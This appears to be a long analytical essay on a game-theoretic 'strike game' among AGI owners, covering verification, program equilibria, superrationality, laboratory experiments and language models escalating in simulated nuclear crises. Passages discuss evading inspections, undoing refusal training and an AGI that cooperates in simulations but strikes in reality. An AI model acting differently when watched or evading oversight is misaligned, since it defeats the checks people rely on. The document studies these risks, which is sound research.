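MIRI would draw the red line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, which rivals could monitor more easily than software research. The aim would be to prevent advanced AI altogether, which keeps N at zero in the strike game. MIRI accepts that such a moratorium would also delay some of the benefits of AI.

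Non-proliferation limits the number of AGI owners but still allows some. If each owner has an independent 1% chance of striking in a year, limiting the number of owners to three instead of ten reduces the annual risk of an attack from 9.6% to 3%. If the owners expected the limit to hold, it would also remove their reason to strike before newcomers arrive.

Either policy is harder to agree on when many states or companies could build AGI, because a single holdout can undo it. Controlling hardware may reduce the number who have to agree. Hendrycks and Khoja think the supply chains for the best AI chips are so fragile that powerful states could block them for months or years.

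Herd hopes the first few owners will act together, which would also limit N but would give a small group power over everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list the misuse of an obedient AGI by whoever controls it as a possible catastrophe. Pooling systems might not even reduce the number of players. If ten owners merge their projects and each keeps a way to seize the joint system, all ten can still strike.

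Trying to consolidate can also provoke the attack it is meant to prevent. In the assurance game with v = 10 and W = 8, a player who trusts the others will hold. But if it learns that a group of rivals is about to shut it out and leave it with a payoff of 5, it does better by striking while it still can. The group could keep the peace by guaranteeing the outsider more than 8, but the outsider would have to believe that the group would keep its promise once the outsider could no longer attack.

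A national project that seeks sole possession of AGI creates the same danger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that in 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Hendrycks and Khoja expect powerful states to see a rival's sole control of superintelligence as an imminent threat to their existence. The danger is greatest when outsiders can see that control coming and can still stop it. Secrecy would shorten that period, but outsiders who discovered a secret project could not easily tell it apart from preparations for a first strike.

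### What inspectors would have to find

Patell and Guest divide verification into two parts. Inspectors must show that the AI systems they know about are either unable or not inclined to attack, and that there are no powerful systems they do not know about.

The first part is difficult even with full access to a model, because anyone with a copy can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. Inspectors would have to check that nobody had done so since their last visit. They would also have to consider whether a permitted system could design a more dangerous successor, or invent a weapon that works without AI. The second part may require tracking large amounts of computing hardware to rule out secret data centres. A developer may resist both kinds of inspection for fear of revealing how its systems work.

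In the strike game, one undetected cheat can take everything, whereas if one of a hundred countries secretly breaks a shared fishing limit, the others still keep most of the benefit.

Suppose each member of an agreement has a 5% chance of starting a secret build-up, and inspectors catch 90% of those who do. The chance that inspectors miss at least one build-up is 1% with two members, 4.9% with ten and 39% with a hundred. To keep that chance at 1%, they would have to catch 98% of build-ups if there are ten members and 99.8% if there are a hundred.

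The threat of inspection might reduce the number of players who try to cheat. A player who gets 40 from peace, 100 from victory and 20 if caught will not cheat if inspectors miss fewer than a quarter of build-ups. If victory is worth 1,000, inspectors must miss fewer than about 2% to deter that player. The players who value victory most, whom inspectors most need to stop, are therefore the hardest to deter.

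Accurate information can also cause a rush at the end. Tan warns that a laggard that learns its rival is nearly ready may deploy an unsafe system first to avoid losing everything. He therefore recommends pairing inspections with a shared prize.

In the strike game, inspections might also raise s, because a complete register of data centres and backup sites would show an attacker what to destroy. Players who depend on surviving an attack would want to keep some sites off the register, and inspectors could not tell those sites from sites used to prepare a strike.

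## Can players cooperate in a single play if they can predict one another?

There are at least two known ways for players to cooperate in a single play without changing the payoffs. They can make binding commitments that depend on each other's commitments, or they can rely on being so alike that they will reach the same decision. Herd, by contrast, thought lasting peace among several AGIs would require ways to coordinate that no human has thought of.

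### Programs that read one another

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, supposes that each player submits a computer program to choose the player's action. Each program can read the others' code before it acts. The programs form a program equilibrium if no player could do better by submitting a different one.

For the prisoner's dilemma, Tennenholtz uses a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of it and otherwise defects. The equivalent program for the strike game strikes unless all the other programs are copies of it.

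Suppose three owners, A, B and C, each value peace at 10 and victory at 15. If all three submit this program, they all hold and get 10 each. If A instead submits a program that always strikes, B's and C's programs detect the difference and strike too, so A expects a third of 15, or 5. If A submits a different program that holds, A gets nothing. So A does best by submitting the same program as the others. Unlike punishment in a repeated game, this punishment comes at the same moment as the strike.

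With N players, an owner who submits a different program expects at most W/N, where W is the value of victory. The program can support peace whenever the value of peace, v, is above W/N. This condition holds in every strike game that is a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. Adding players makes the threat harsher by lowering W/N. Suppose victory is worth 25 and peace 10. With two players, a deviator expects 12.5, so the program fails. A third player reduces that to 8.3, which is less than peace is worth, and the program works.

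Tennenholtz also proves a one-shot version of the folk theorem for any number of players. It shows that programs can sustain in equilibrium any outcome the players could reach by choosing independently, as long as each player gets at least its guaranteed minimum, which is 5 in the three-player example. So programs could also support an arrangement in which A strikes 40% of the time while B and C always hold. A would expect 12, and B and C only 6 each, but either would get at most 5 by refusing. General attack is still an equilibrium, since nobody gains by holding if every other program always strikes. The owners would have to agree beforehand on which program to submit.

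### Commitments without software

Players can also make conditional commitments without submitting programs, as a shop does when it promises to match any competitor's price. In *A commitment folk theorem*, Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) prove a similar result for commitments in general. For any two-player game, they construct a set of commitment devices that can support every feasible outcome in which each player gets at least its guaranteed minimum. A player can always decline to commit and play the original game instead. The same technique works with more than two players.

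In one example, a divorcing couple face a prisoner's dilemma, and each can hire a lawyer. Tough lawyers are always aggressive, while flexible lawyers cooperate with other flexible lawyers and are aggressive towards everyone else. If each lawyer knows the other's type, neither spouse can do better than to hire a flexible lawyer, and the two flexible lawyers then cooperate.

The lawyers respond to whom the other side has hired, not to what that person finally does. This avoids the circularity of making each player's action depend on the other's. If two players each promise to do whatever the other does, both peace and war are consistent with their promises. If the first promises to match the second, and the second promises to do the opposite of the first, no outcome is consistent with both promises.

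The theorem of Kalai and colleagues covers more outcomes than Tennenholtz's because their players can also hold a joint lottery. Each player picks a number between 0 and 1, and the devices add the two and keep only the fractional part, so neither player alone can bias the result. Peace in the strike game requires no lottery, but both players must settle on the same commitment, which Kalai and colleagues think is fairly likely if the players can talk first. Kalai and colleagues describe their devices as mathematical constructs and leave it to others to study which ones are realistic.

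### How such commitments can fail

A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself is fragile. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) points out that two communities might write slightly different versions, which would then defect against each other. With ten owners, a one-character difference in one program would make all ten strike.

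The arrangement can also fail if just one player's program is hidden. Suppose nine owners publish their programs and the tenth keeps its own secret. If the nine programs treat the secret one as a mismatch, they strike. If they ignore it and hold, its owner can strike alone and get 15 instead of 10. The problem is smaller in the assurance game, where the owner of the secret program would prefer to hold after reading the others. Kalai and colleagues mention earlier disagreement over whether commitments that others cannot observe have any effect, and leave partly observable commitments for future work.

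A program must also bind its owner. Tennenholtz's computer runs the programs to determine what each player will do, but it need not carry out those actions itself. An owner who could override his program, or who had a hidden second AGI, could submit the peaceful program and strike anyway, so inspectors would have to rule out both overrides and hidden AGIs. The other programs must also be able to respond before the strike disables them.

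### Programs that tolerate differences

Later programs respond to what another program would do rather than to the text of its code. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies programs that try to prove things about one another. One, as Cooper and colleagues describe it, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, and two of these programs cooperate with each other. But proving anything about a large neural network may be impossible, and according to a note added to the paper in 2021, nobody had yet proved equivalent results for programs with bounded resources.

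In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) proposes a program that cooperates with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates its opponent playing against it and copies what the opponent does. If the opponent is the same kind of program, it may run its own simulation, creating a chain. With ε at 5%, the chain contains 19 simulations on average. It ends when one program cooperates without running a simulation, and every program above it then cooperates too. Oesterheld compares the program to Tit for Tat.

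The obvious extension to three players is for each program to simulate both of the others. Each simulation can then start two more, and Cooper and colleagues show that the process may run for ever. By their formula, it would finish only about 5% of the time when ε is 5%.

Programs can get around this by each simulating a single rival chosen at random. Cooper and colleagues show that this supports cooperation in a three-player prisoner's dilemma if ε is at most one third. It also works in the strike game. With three owners, v = 10, W = 15 and ε = 5%, an owner who always strikes causes each of the other two to strike about 90% of the time, and so expects a payoff of about 5.5. With ten owners, each of the others strikes about 68% of the time, and the attacker expects only 2.2.

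The method works in these games because striking back punishes everyone, so a program doesn't need to know who defected first. It would need to know this to use a milder punishment aimed only at the offender. Simulating one rival may not be enough to find out, because a rival that defects may only be punishing a third player.

Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs a shared source of random numbers. Each program uses the numbers to work out its place in an imaginary repeated game, and simulates all the players at earlier points in that game. The simulations therefore end, and the program can determine who defected first. Cooper and colleagues use these programs to prove a folk theorem for any number of players. Without shared random numbers, simulation cannot support every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem, but it can still support peace in the strike game whenever v is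 above W/N.

In this design, a simulated program cannot tell that it is in a simulation. If an AGI could tell, it could hold in every simulation and strike in the real game.

Programs may also lack information about what their rivals want. *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) extends Oesterheld's approach to programs that can reveal private information on condition that others do the same. In the assurance game, this could let an owner show that he values peace more than victory without revealing this to a rival who discloses nothing.

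### Hofstadter's twenty friends

Players who cannot read each other's programs might still predict each other if they reason alike. Douglas Hofstadter tested this in 1983 in a column for *Scientific American*, reprinted in his *Metamagical Themas* (1985). He wrote to twenty friends and asked each to choose, without consulting anyone, whether to cooperate or defect. Each friend's choice applied in a separate two-player prisoner's dilemma with each of the other nineteen. In each game, mutual cooperation paid both players $3 and mutual defection paid both $1. If only one defected, the defector got $5 and the cooperator got nothing. Each player would therefore get $57 in total if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected.

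Hofstadter hoped that all twenty players would cooperate. He argued that if there is a rational answer, every rational person in the same position will reach it, so either all will cooperate or all will defect. Each of them does better if all cooperate. He called players superrational if they reason this way and rely on the others to do so too.

Fourteen friends defected and six cooperated, so the defectors got $43 each and the cooperators $15. Hofstadter thought that some of the six had cooperated for the wrong reasons. One tossed a coin, and another didn't want an international magazine to record him as a defector. The test was informal, and the friends knew that Hofstadter might publish their answers, but it gives little sign that intelligent people become superrational on their own.

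In the strike game, superrational players would all hold if v is above W/N, which is also the condition for peace in a program equilibrium. If v is below W/N, they would all strike.

Cooperating is less risky in Hofstadter's game than in the strike game, because one defector costs a cooperator only $3. His friend Bob Wolf, a mathematician, invented a game closer to the strike game. Twenty people each decide whether to press a button. Anyone who presses it gets $100. If nobody presses it, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who refrained get nothing. Refraining is better if the chance that all nineteen others refrain is above 10%, which requires each to be about 89% likely to refrain. Wolf said he would press the button.

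Hofstadter worried that similar minds could make this game more dangerous. A player who wavers slightly may realise that the others are probably wavering too, which gives everyone more reason to press. He thought clever players might fall into this "reverberant doubt" faster than slow ones.

### Newcomb's problem

Decision theorists disagree about whether one player's choice should count as evidence about another's. In Newcomb's problem, you get an opaque box and can also take a visible $1,000. The box contains $1 million only if someone predicted that you would leave the $1,000. Your choice now cannot affect what is in the box.

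*Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis, 1979) argues that the prisoner's dilemma and Newcomb's problem are the same. Suppose you and another prisoner can each take $1,000, and each gets $1 million only if the other declines the $1,000. The other prisoner is like a replica of you, though perhaps not a very good one, and their choice serves as the prediction of yours.

Evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best news, counting what the act indicates about other people's choices. If the two prisoners choose alike with probability p, declining the $1,000 is worth p × $1,000,000 on average, and taking it is worth $1,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000,000. Declining is better when p is above 0.5005, so the theory recommends declining even if the prisoners are poor replicas of each other.

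Under causal decision theory, only an act's effects count. Since your choice does not affect the other prisoner's, taking the money always leaves you $1,000 better off. Lewis accepts this argument no matter how similar the prisoners are. Schmidt-Petri (2004), in *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners Dilemmas*, agrees if the game is played once, but recommends declining the money if it repeats indefinitely.

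### How alike the players must be

In the strike game with v = 10 and W = 15, a causal theorist strikes, since striking is better whatever the others do. For an evidential theorist, it depends on how likely each rival is to make the same choice. Call this probability m and suppose that rivals match or differ independently of one another. Holding is then worth

v m^(N−1),

because a single dissenter leaves all who hold with nothing. Striking is worth

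W(1 − (1 − m)^N) / (N m),

which allows for the rivals who also strike.

| N | m above which holding is best | Chance that all rivals hold at that m |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.02 |

As players are added, the required similarity first falls, because a player who strikes expects to share the chance of victory with more rivals, and then rises towards certainty. In a large group, an evidential player may hold even though it expects someone to strike, because its own strike would probably be one of many. In a ten-player game, each rival must match a player's choice to hold with a probability of about 99.4% for there to be a 95% chance that all nine hold.

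The number of players matters less if their choices differ only when something affects the whole group. Suppose there is a chance r that all the others will choose as you do, and otherwise each is equally likely to hold or strike. With two players, holding is best when r is above 0.71. With ten, r only has to be above 0.26. The main danger to superrational peace is therefore that individual players will choose differently from the rest.

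The causal theorist objects that none of this gives a player a reason to hold, because the player's choice won't affect whether the rivals strike. Holding only gives up a better payoff. Hofstadter replies by imagining sealed envelopes that contain other people's answers to a sum you have also done. If you correct a mistake in your own answer, you change your mind about what is in the envelopes without changing their contents. He thinks a player who finds a compelling argument for striking should likewise expect the others to have found it. Leslie (1991) goes further, arguing that if someone really is your double, you can ensure what he does by doing it yourself. Leslie calls this "quasi-causing" and considers it as good as causing for getting things done.

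Lewis accepts that a player who holds will probably face like-minded players who also hold, but denies that this makes holding rational. The dispute matters less in the assurance game, where a causal theorist can treat his own inclination to hold as evidence that similar rivals will hold. If he expects them to hold, holding is best by his own standard.

Software may meet the required conditions more easily than people do. Lewis points out that a replica could be a pattern of bits in a computer, and identical programs given the same inputs could match almost perfectly. Cooper and colleagues suggest that AI agents might be able to read one another's code, although they think the same models could apply to transparent human institutions. But in Herd's scenario, the owner decides whether to attack. Two identical AGIs that obey different people can receive different orders, so reading their code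 or knowing they are copies does not show whether either will strike.

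## What do experiments with people and language models show?

In an assurance game, a player should refrain from attacking only if it trusts its rivals enough. Calculation alone cannot show how much people trust one another, so psychologists and economists have run experiments in which pairs of people can attack each other with small sums of money at stake.

### Striking out of fear

Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013), in *Preemptive strike*, introduced a game in which two people each start with 1,500 yen and have 60 seconds to press a button. The first to press loses 100 yen, while the other loses 1,000 yen and can no longer press. If neither presses, both keep all their money. Someone who cares only about money and does not expect an attack should never press.

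A follow-up study, *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017), reports that almost half the participants pressed the button when both players had a working one. When only one player did, one participant in 26 pressed it. A spiteful person could have done the same harm at the same price in either version, so fear of the other player explains most of the attacks.

The fear was also justified. A participant kept 1,500 yen if neither person pressed, 1,400 after a successful strike, and 500 after being attacked. If two people who both press are equally likely to be faster, holding earns more on average than pressing only when the other's chance of pressing is below about 18%. Far more than 18% pressed, so a participant would have earned more on average by pressing.

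The 2017 study repeated the game with 176 students at Hokkaido University in Japan. Each started with 1,000 yen, about $9, and a strike cost the attacker 100 yen and the victim 500. This time 19.3% attacked. The smaller possible loss may have made people less afraid, although the new game also lasted only 30 seconds.

If the victim's payoff is subtracted from each payoff, the results have the same proportions as the assurance game with v = 10 and W = 8. In that game, a player with one rival should hold if the rival's chance of striking is below one third, so the students who held made the better choice. With two rivals, the limit drops to about 19% for each, almost exactly the rate at which the students pressed. With nine, it drops to 5%. If ten people each pressed independently at the 2017 rate, the chance of at least one attack would be 88%, compared with 35% for two people. The figure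 for ten is an extrapolation, because each student faced only one rival and people facing nine might be more afraid.

Both studies also divided participants into groups according to whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. *The Preemptive Strike Game* predicted that people would attack members of their own group less often. In the 2013 study, 29% attacked a member of their own group and 32% attacked a member of the other, but the difference was not significant. In the 2017 study, the two rates were identical. Because a shared taste in painting is a weak bond, we can learn little from these results about allies or old enemies.

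Individuals differed much more. In 2017, 30 of the 100 men pressed the button, but only 4 of the 76 women did. That fits the earlier point that the risk of an attack can depend more on who the players are than on how many there are.

### Arms races in the laboratory

Abbink and de Haan (2014), in *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, had pairs of people build up earnings over many rounds. In any round, a player could "deactivate" the other, who then lost all past earnings, earned much less in future and could not retaliate. Abbink and de Haan used four versions of the game to separate spite, fear of spite and trust. They found no pure spite but a strong fear of it, and mutual trust considerably reduced hostility.

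In *Arms Races and Conflict*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019) report that as many as 80% of participants struck out of fear. This figure cannot be compared directly with the rates in the button game, because a player who does not strike in one round of the longer game may still strike in a later one.

Abbink and colleagues then added weapons. They paired 228 students at Monash University in Australia for 13 rounds. In each of the first 12, a player earned between A$1.70 and A$3.40 from a lottery and could buy one "rocket" for A$1. A strike cost A$1.50. It ruined only the opponent if the attacker had more rockets, both players if they had the same number, and only the attacker if the attacker had fewer. A ruined player lost all past lottery earnings and received only a tenth of later ones.

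| Version | Pairs in which someone struck |
|---|---|
| Players see each other's rockets | 13 of 29 (45%) |
| Players see only their own rockets | 3 of 29 (10%) |
| One player starts half a rocket ahead, rockets visible | 21 of 30 (70%) |
| The same head start, with trade | 7 of 26 (27%) |

When students could see each other's rockets, none attacked an equally armed rival. In 17 pairs, one student got ahead, and 13 of those pairs ended in a strike. The students held back when an attack would have ruined them too, which supports nuclear strategists' emphasis on second-strike capability.

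Hiding the rockets made strikes much rarer. In 16 pairs one player had more rockets without knowing it, and none of those players struck. The three strikes that did occur ruined both players, and one attacker later said they had pressed the button by mistake. Secrecy protected the weaker player by making an attack a gamble, which is a reason to worry about inspections that reveal exactly what each side has. But secrecy did not stop the arms race. Players spent an average of A$7.60 on rockets, about the same as the A$7.22 they spent when they could see each other's.

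The hidden version also differs from Herd's scenario in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* because the students could learn nothing about their rival's strength. An AGI owner who hides his own preparations may still know a good deal about his rivals' preparations, and can wait until he is sure of winning.

A small lead was more dangerous than a large one. When one player began half a rocket ahead, 15 of the 21 strikes came while the gap was still half a rocket. Seven of the nine peaceful pairs had a gap of at least one and a half rockets, too wide for a single purchase to reverse. A leader with a smaller advantage had reason to strike before the other player caught up.

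Trade reduced strikes in these unequal pairs from 70% to 27%. The two players bargained over A$7 in every round, and most agreed to split it equally. A strike ended the trade, so the attacker lost future income in addition to paying for the attack. In the strike game, adding trade corresponds to raising v. Trade would do less to restrain an owner whose AGI could produce everything he wanted without trading partners.

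Players in these games may have attacked to save money as well as out of fear. A player who expected to buy a rocket in every remaining round could save money by spending A$1.50 on a strike, much as the rivals modelled by McBride and Skaperdas could save on arms by fighting. In a survey after the experiment, 82% of those who bought rockets in the first two versions said they did so for protection, and fewer than 5% said they wanted to deactivate the other player.

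Abbink, Dong and Huang later studied preventive war in *Preventive Wars* (2022), an experiment in which a declining power must decide whether to fight before its rival grows stronger. War was less likely when the expected shift in power was smaller, when the rising power could commit itself, when players could communicate, and when they interacted repeatedly. An experimenter can make a commitment binding through the rules of the game, but AGI owners would have to find their own way to do so.

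Students in the rocket game earned A$31.50 on average, and their choices may be a poor guide to how leaders who control AGI would act. Abbink and colleagues acknowledge that ruining another student's earnings is not like annihilating a country. Larger stakes could make people more reluctant to attack but also more afraid of being attacked, so it is hard to say whether attacks would become more or less common.

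A more basic limitation is that a strike costs money in both the button game and the rocket game, so they test the assurance game, not the prisoner's dilemma. Herd's owner expects to gain the whole future by winning, and these games do not show how many people would refuse a prize worth more than peace.

### Group size

The experiments on first strikes used pairs of players. In experiments with larger groups, people usually choose whether to contribute money or limit competition, and the results differ partly because adding people changes how much they gain by cooperating.

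*Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas* (Martínez-Martínez and Normann, 2025) reviews this work. Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994) ran public-goods games with groups of 4, 10, 40 and 100. In these games, each person can keep money or put it in a common pool, and everyone in the group receives a return on each dollar in the pool. If the return is 30 cents, a contributor loses 70 cents on every dollar given, whatever the size of the group. But the dollar produces a total of $1.20 for a group of four and $30 for a group of a hundred, so a person who cares about the others has much more reason to give in the larger group.

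Diederich and colleagues (2016) tested 1,110 people in groups of 10, 40 and 100 and found that contributions rose with group size. Nosenzo and colleagues (2015) compared groups of four and eight and found that the larger groups contributed more when the return to each member was low but less when it was high. Perhaps cooperation in a small group is hardly worthwhile when the return is low, but when the return is high it is already worthwhile, and extra members mainly add doubt about what the others will do.

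In markets, extra firms make cooperation harder to sustain. Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2004) studied markets of two to five firms that choose how much to produce. If price falls linearly with total output and production costs nothing, a firm that breaks an agreement to limit output while the others keep it can raise its profit by 12.5% in a market of two and by 80% in a market of five. Cooperation could therefore fall because breaking the agreement is more profitable, not because of the number of firms as such.

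Hamburger and colleagues had avoided this problem by holding the stakes constant. Martínez-Martínez and Normann did something similar in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with groups of two, three, four, six and nine. In one version, a player got 14 if everyone cooperated, 10 if everyone defected, 18 for defecting alone and 6 for cooperating alone. These payoffs were the same for every group size, so the patience needed to sustain cooperation was too.

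Martínez-Martínez and Normann found that cooperation fell as groups grew, even though players could change their choice at any moment in games that ended at random after a minute on average. They attribute the fall to uncertainty about the other players. The finding supports the argument that adding players can weaken trust even if the rewards stay the same.

A single defector does much less harm in this experiment than in the strike game. With nine players, one defector reduces each cooperator's payoff from 14 to 13. An experiment by Boczoń and colleagues (2024), with groups of two, four and ten, is closer to the strike game because a player's cooperation succeeds only if all the others cooperate. But it was also a repeated game, so players could respond to a defection in the next round.

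A direct test would let one strike end the game for all the other players, and would vary the number of players while keeping v and W fixed. None of the experiments with people described here does this. Chupilkin's comparison of language models in groups of two and three comes closer. War was more common in the groups of three, but it is unclear whether the models respond to such games as people do.

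### Language models in nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models (OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games. On every turn, each side announced an intention and secretly chose an action, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one to represent an accident.

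At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. When one side took a nuclear step, its opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. But the models rarely chose all-out war. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the accident rule turned a lesser action into a full attack.

Two of these three cases occurred in a scenario about the fear of a first strike. Gemini chose all-out war by the fourth turn against GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning against Gemini, and the accident rule escalated it to all-out war. But models did not always escalate in this scenario. In its game against Gemini, Claude recognised that each side might be mistaking defensive preparations for an attack, and chose to de-escalate on the fourth turn.

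GPT-5.2 played very differently when games had a deadline. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight with a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games, counting the one against itself, and in every game with a deadline. This resembles the collapse of cooperation near a known last round. But the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, and Payne cautions that the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

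One game shows that a player's past restraint may be a poor guide to what it does next. GPT-5.2 acted with restraint for 18 turns and often did less than it had threatened. On the nineteenth turn it chose a large nuclear campaign, which the accident rule turned into all-out war. Gemini had just predicted a conventional attack, citing GPT-5.2's habit of not following through.

The games between copies of the same model are also relevant to the hope that similar minds will cooperate. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear threats and posturing. Two copies of Claude crossed the nuclear threshold on the fourth turn, and their game ended on the seventh. These games are not a strict test of superrationality, because the copies had different roles and did not know each other's choices in advance, but they do show that using the same model on both sides does not guarantee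 peace.

Payne's instructions may account for some of the aggression. In one scenario they included the warning that "this opportunity may not come again", which Claude cited when it escalated. The models also played leaders with assigned personalities, some of them tolerant of risk. A model that acts aggressively in such a role may be playing its part well, so its behavior is weak evidence of what it would advise a real leader to do.

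Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran an earlier experiment with a simpler game. They entered older models from the same three companies in tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. They set the chance that a match would end after each round at 10%, 25% or 75%. At 75%, matches are too short on average for the threat of permanent retaliation to sustain cooperation.

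Gemini exploited cooperative opponents. OpenAI's models remained highly cooperative, which badly hurt their results against hostile opponents. Claude was the most willing to restore cooperation after a betrayal. Payne sees striking parallels between these results and the nuclear crises. The parallel is clear for Gemini, but nobody would have expected Claude's readiness to use nuclear weapons from its forgiving play in the tournaments. The two experiments used different versions of Claude, so the change could come from the model as well as the game. Neither experiment covers the newer models that all three companies have since released.

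### Language models in an AI race

*Humans Are More Diverse*, published in August 2026, tested seven language models in races based on the model by Han and colleagues. The two-company version reproduces an experiment that Domingos and Han had run with people. In each round, a company chooses safe development, which moves it forward 1 step, or unsafe development, which moves it forward 1.5 steps. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20% chance of ending after each one. The company in front at the end wins 100, or shares it in a tie.

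Companies also earn something in every round. With two companies, each earns 1 if both are safe and 2 if both are unsafe. If only one is unsafe, it earns 2.4 and the other earns 0.6. A setback may wipe out everything the winner has earned. The chance of this is the share of rounds in which the winner was unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

In a race of nine rounds, the average length, two companies that are always safe get 59 each. If one of them is unsafe in a single round, it wins the whole prize. With a maximum risk of 60%, it can expect about 103, and its rival about 9. This somewhat resembles the temptation to strike first, although a company that falls behind can respond by becoming unsafe too.

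In a comparison planned in advance, Domingos and Han found no clear difference in how people behaved at the two higher levels of risk. They also found that unsafe choices were linked to what the rival had just done, whether the player was ahead or behind, and the player's own first choice. These links are more tentative because Domingos and Han had not planned this analysis in advance, but they suggest that people respond to one another during a race, not only to the stated risk.

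The language models played more extreme and less varied strategies than people did. Models with similar overall rates of unsafe development could also respond quite differently to risk, a rival's choices and their position in the race. An average rate, for one model or all seven, is therefore a poor guide to how a particular model would act at a critical moment.

Some of the models' choices may have been mistakes. A model could recall the rules well but lose track of the state of the race or miscalculate its expected payoff. Supplying the correct arithmetic or relabeling the answers could change later choices, even though the game stayed the same. People miscalculate too, but they would be less likely to change strategy because of a new label.

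In races with three, four and five companies, unsafe development did not rise or fall steadily as companies were added, and the pattern depended on the model and the personality its prompt gave it. Adding companies also reduced the reward for restraint. In a nine-round race where everyone is always safe, each company gets 59 if there are two companies but only about 18 if there are five. A company that is unsafe in a single round while the rest stay safe still expects about 93 in the five-company race when the maximum risk is 60%. Even if the models had become steadily more reckless as companies were added, the cause might have been the smaller reward for restraint rather than the number of rivals.

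## Do AI developers and states meet the game's assumptions?

The base strike game assumes that one strike leaves every rival unable to respond. The two leading AI countries, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons, so to prevent a response, either one would have to disable the other's nuclear weapons as well as its AI.

### Could AI defeat a nuclear deterrent?

Some writers think AI could build an impenetrable missile defence, or find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers so that a first strike could destroy them. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) review these worries in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* and add that AI could threaten the systems governments use to command their nuclear forces.

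Destroying most of an arsenal may not be enough because, as Patell and Guest point out, the attacker must reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a level it finds acceptable. An attack that destroyed 99% of 300 warheads would leave three, each able to destroy a city. Patell and Guest think it is far from clear that AI could make a decisive advantage possible, and they cite a forthcoming study by Coates, who considers it unlikely.

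*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) presents five papers commissioned by RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. In one, the political scientist James Fearon argues that a nuclear power could counter each of these threats, even without an AGI of its own. It could hide its missiles among decoys, keep bombers in the air, or move submarines into large lakes where enemy navies cannot follow. If missile defence became very good, the nuclear power could smuggle bombs into the attacker's cities instead. It could protect its command systems by cutting them off from outside networks and checking orders against codes printed on paper.

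Fearon also doubts that an attacker could ever know that its plan would work. A disarming strike depends on thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody can rehearse it against the real target. Suppose 1,000 steps must all succeed. If each is 99.9% reliable, the strike works 37% of the time, and if each is 99.99% reliable, it works 90% of the time. Spare missiles would let the attacker tolerate some failures, but without a realistic test even a superintelligent adviser might not know whether each step's reliability was closer to 99.9% or 99.99%.

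He admits that he has no answer to an AGI that could brainwash or blackmail the people who control the weapons. Rendall and colleagues think humans may be unable to do this kind of analysis, much as gorillas would be unable to work out how humans might defeat them. That is a good reason not to be certain that deterrence will survive, but it gives no particular reason to think a strike would succeed, and an owner who is unsure has reason to wait.

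The argument also assumes that retaliation would hurt the attacker. A state could lose its cities, but Herd's attacker might hide underground or leave Earth, and in the worst case might be willing to rebuild civilisation from nothing. Nuclear weapons would deter such a person much less than they would deter a government that wanted to keep its country.

### Attacking the AI and attacking the weapons

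One reader told Herd that he overestimated how strongly the world favours offence. Herd's reason, given in a footnote to his post, was that setting off explosions by surprise is easier than stopping them. The reader thought biotechnology came closest to Herd's description, but doubted that most other fields favoured offence so strongly that whoever went first would win.

Fearon expects AI to favour defence in a conventional war when both sides have it. An army that wants territory has to cross open ground, and better surveillance and targeting make that more dangerous. He also thinks cyberattacks could discourage offensives, because a commander who doesn't know whether the enemy has broken into his systems can't be sure that a complicated plan will work. But a side that can find every intrusion into its own networks while disabling the enemy's networks could gain a large advantage for a while.

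Biological weapons fit Herd's picture better, because a small group might cause enormous harm before anyone could respond. But a pathogen might also infect the attacker's own population, which would reduce W in the strike game.

Data centres are easier targets than nuclear forces. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote in 2025 that developers could not then prevent sabotage or a missile attack by a well-resourced state, and that either would probably halt work at a data centre almost immediately. Karl Mueller, a RAND researcher who wrote another of the five papers, notes that defenders have to protect many parts of an AI industry, from chip factories and power lines to researchers, while an attacker can pick the weakest.

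In the strike game, s is the chance that a strike disables a given rival, but what counts as disabling depends on how the rival could retaliate. Suppose an attack has a 95% chance of shutting down a rival's AI projects and a 5% chance of disarming its nuclear forces. If the rival can retaliate only with its AI, s is 95%. If it would retaliate with nuclear weapons, s is at most 5%. A strike might therefore be decisive between two companies even though the same strike would be suicidal between two nuclear powers.

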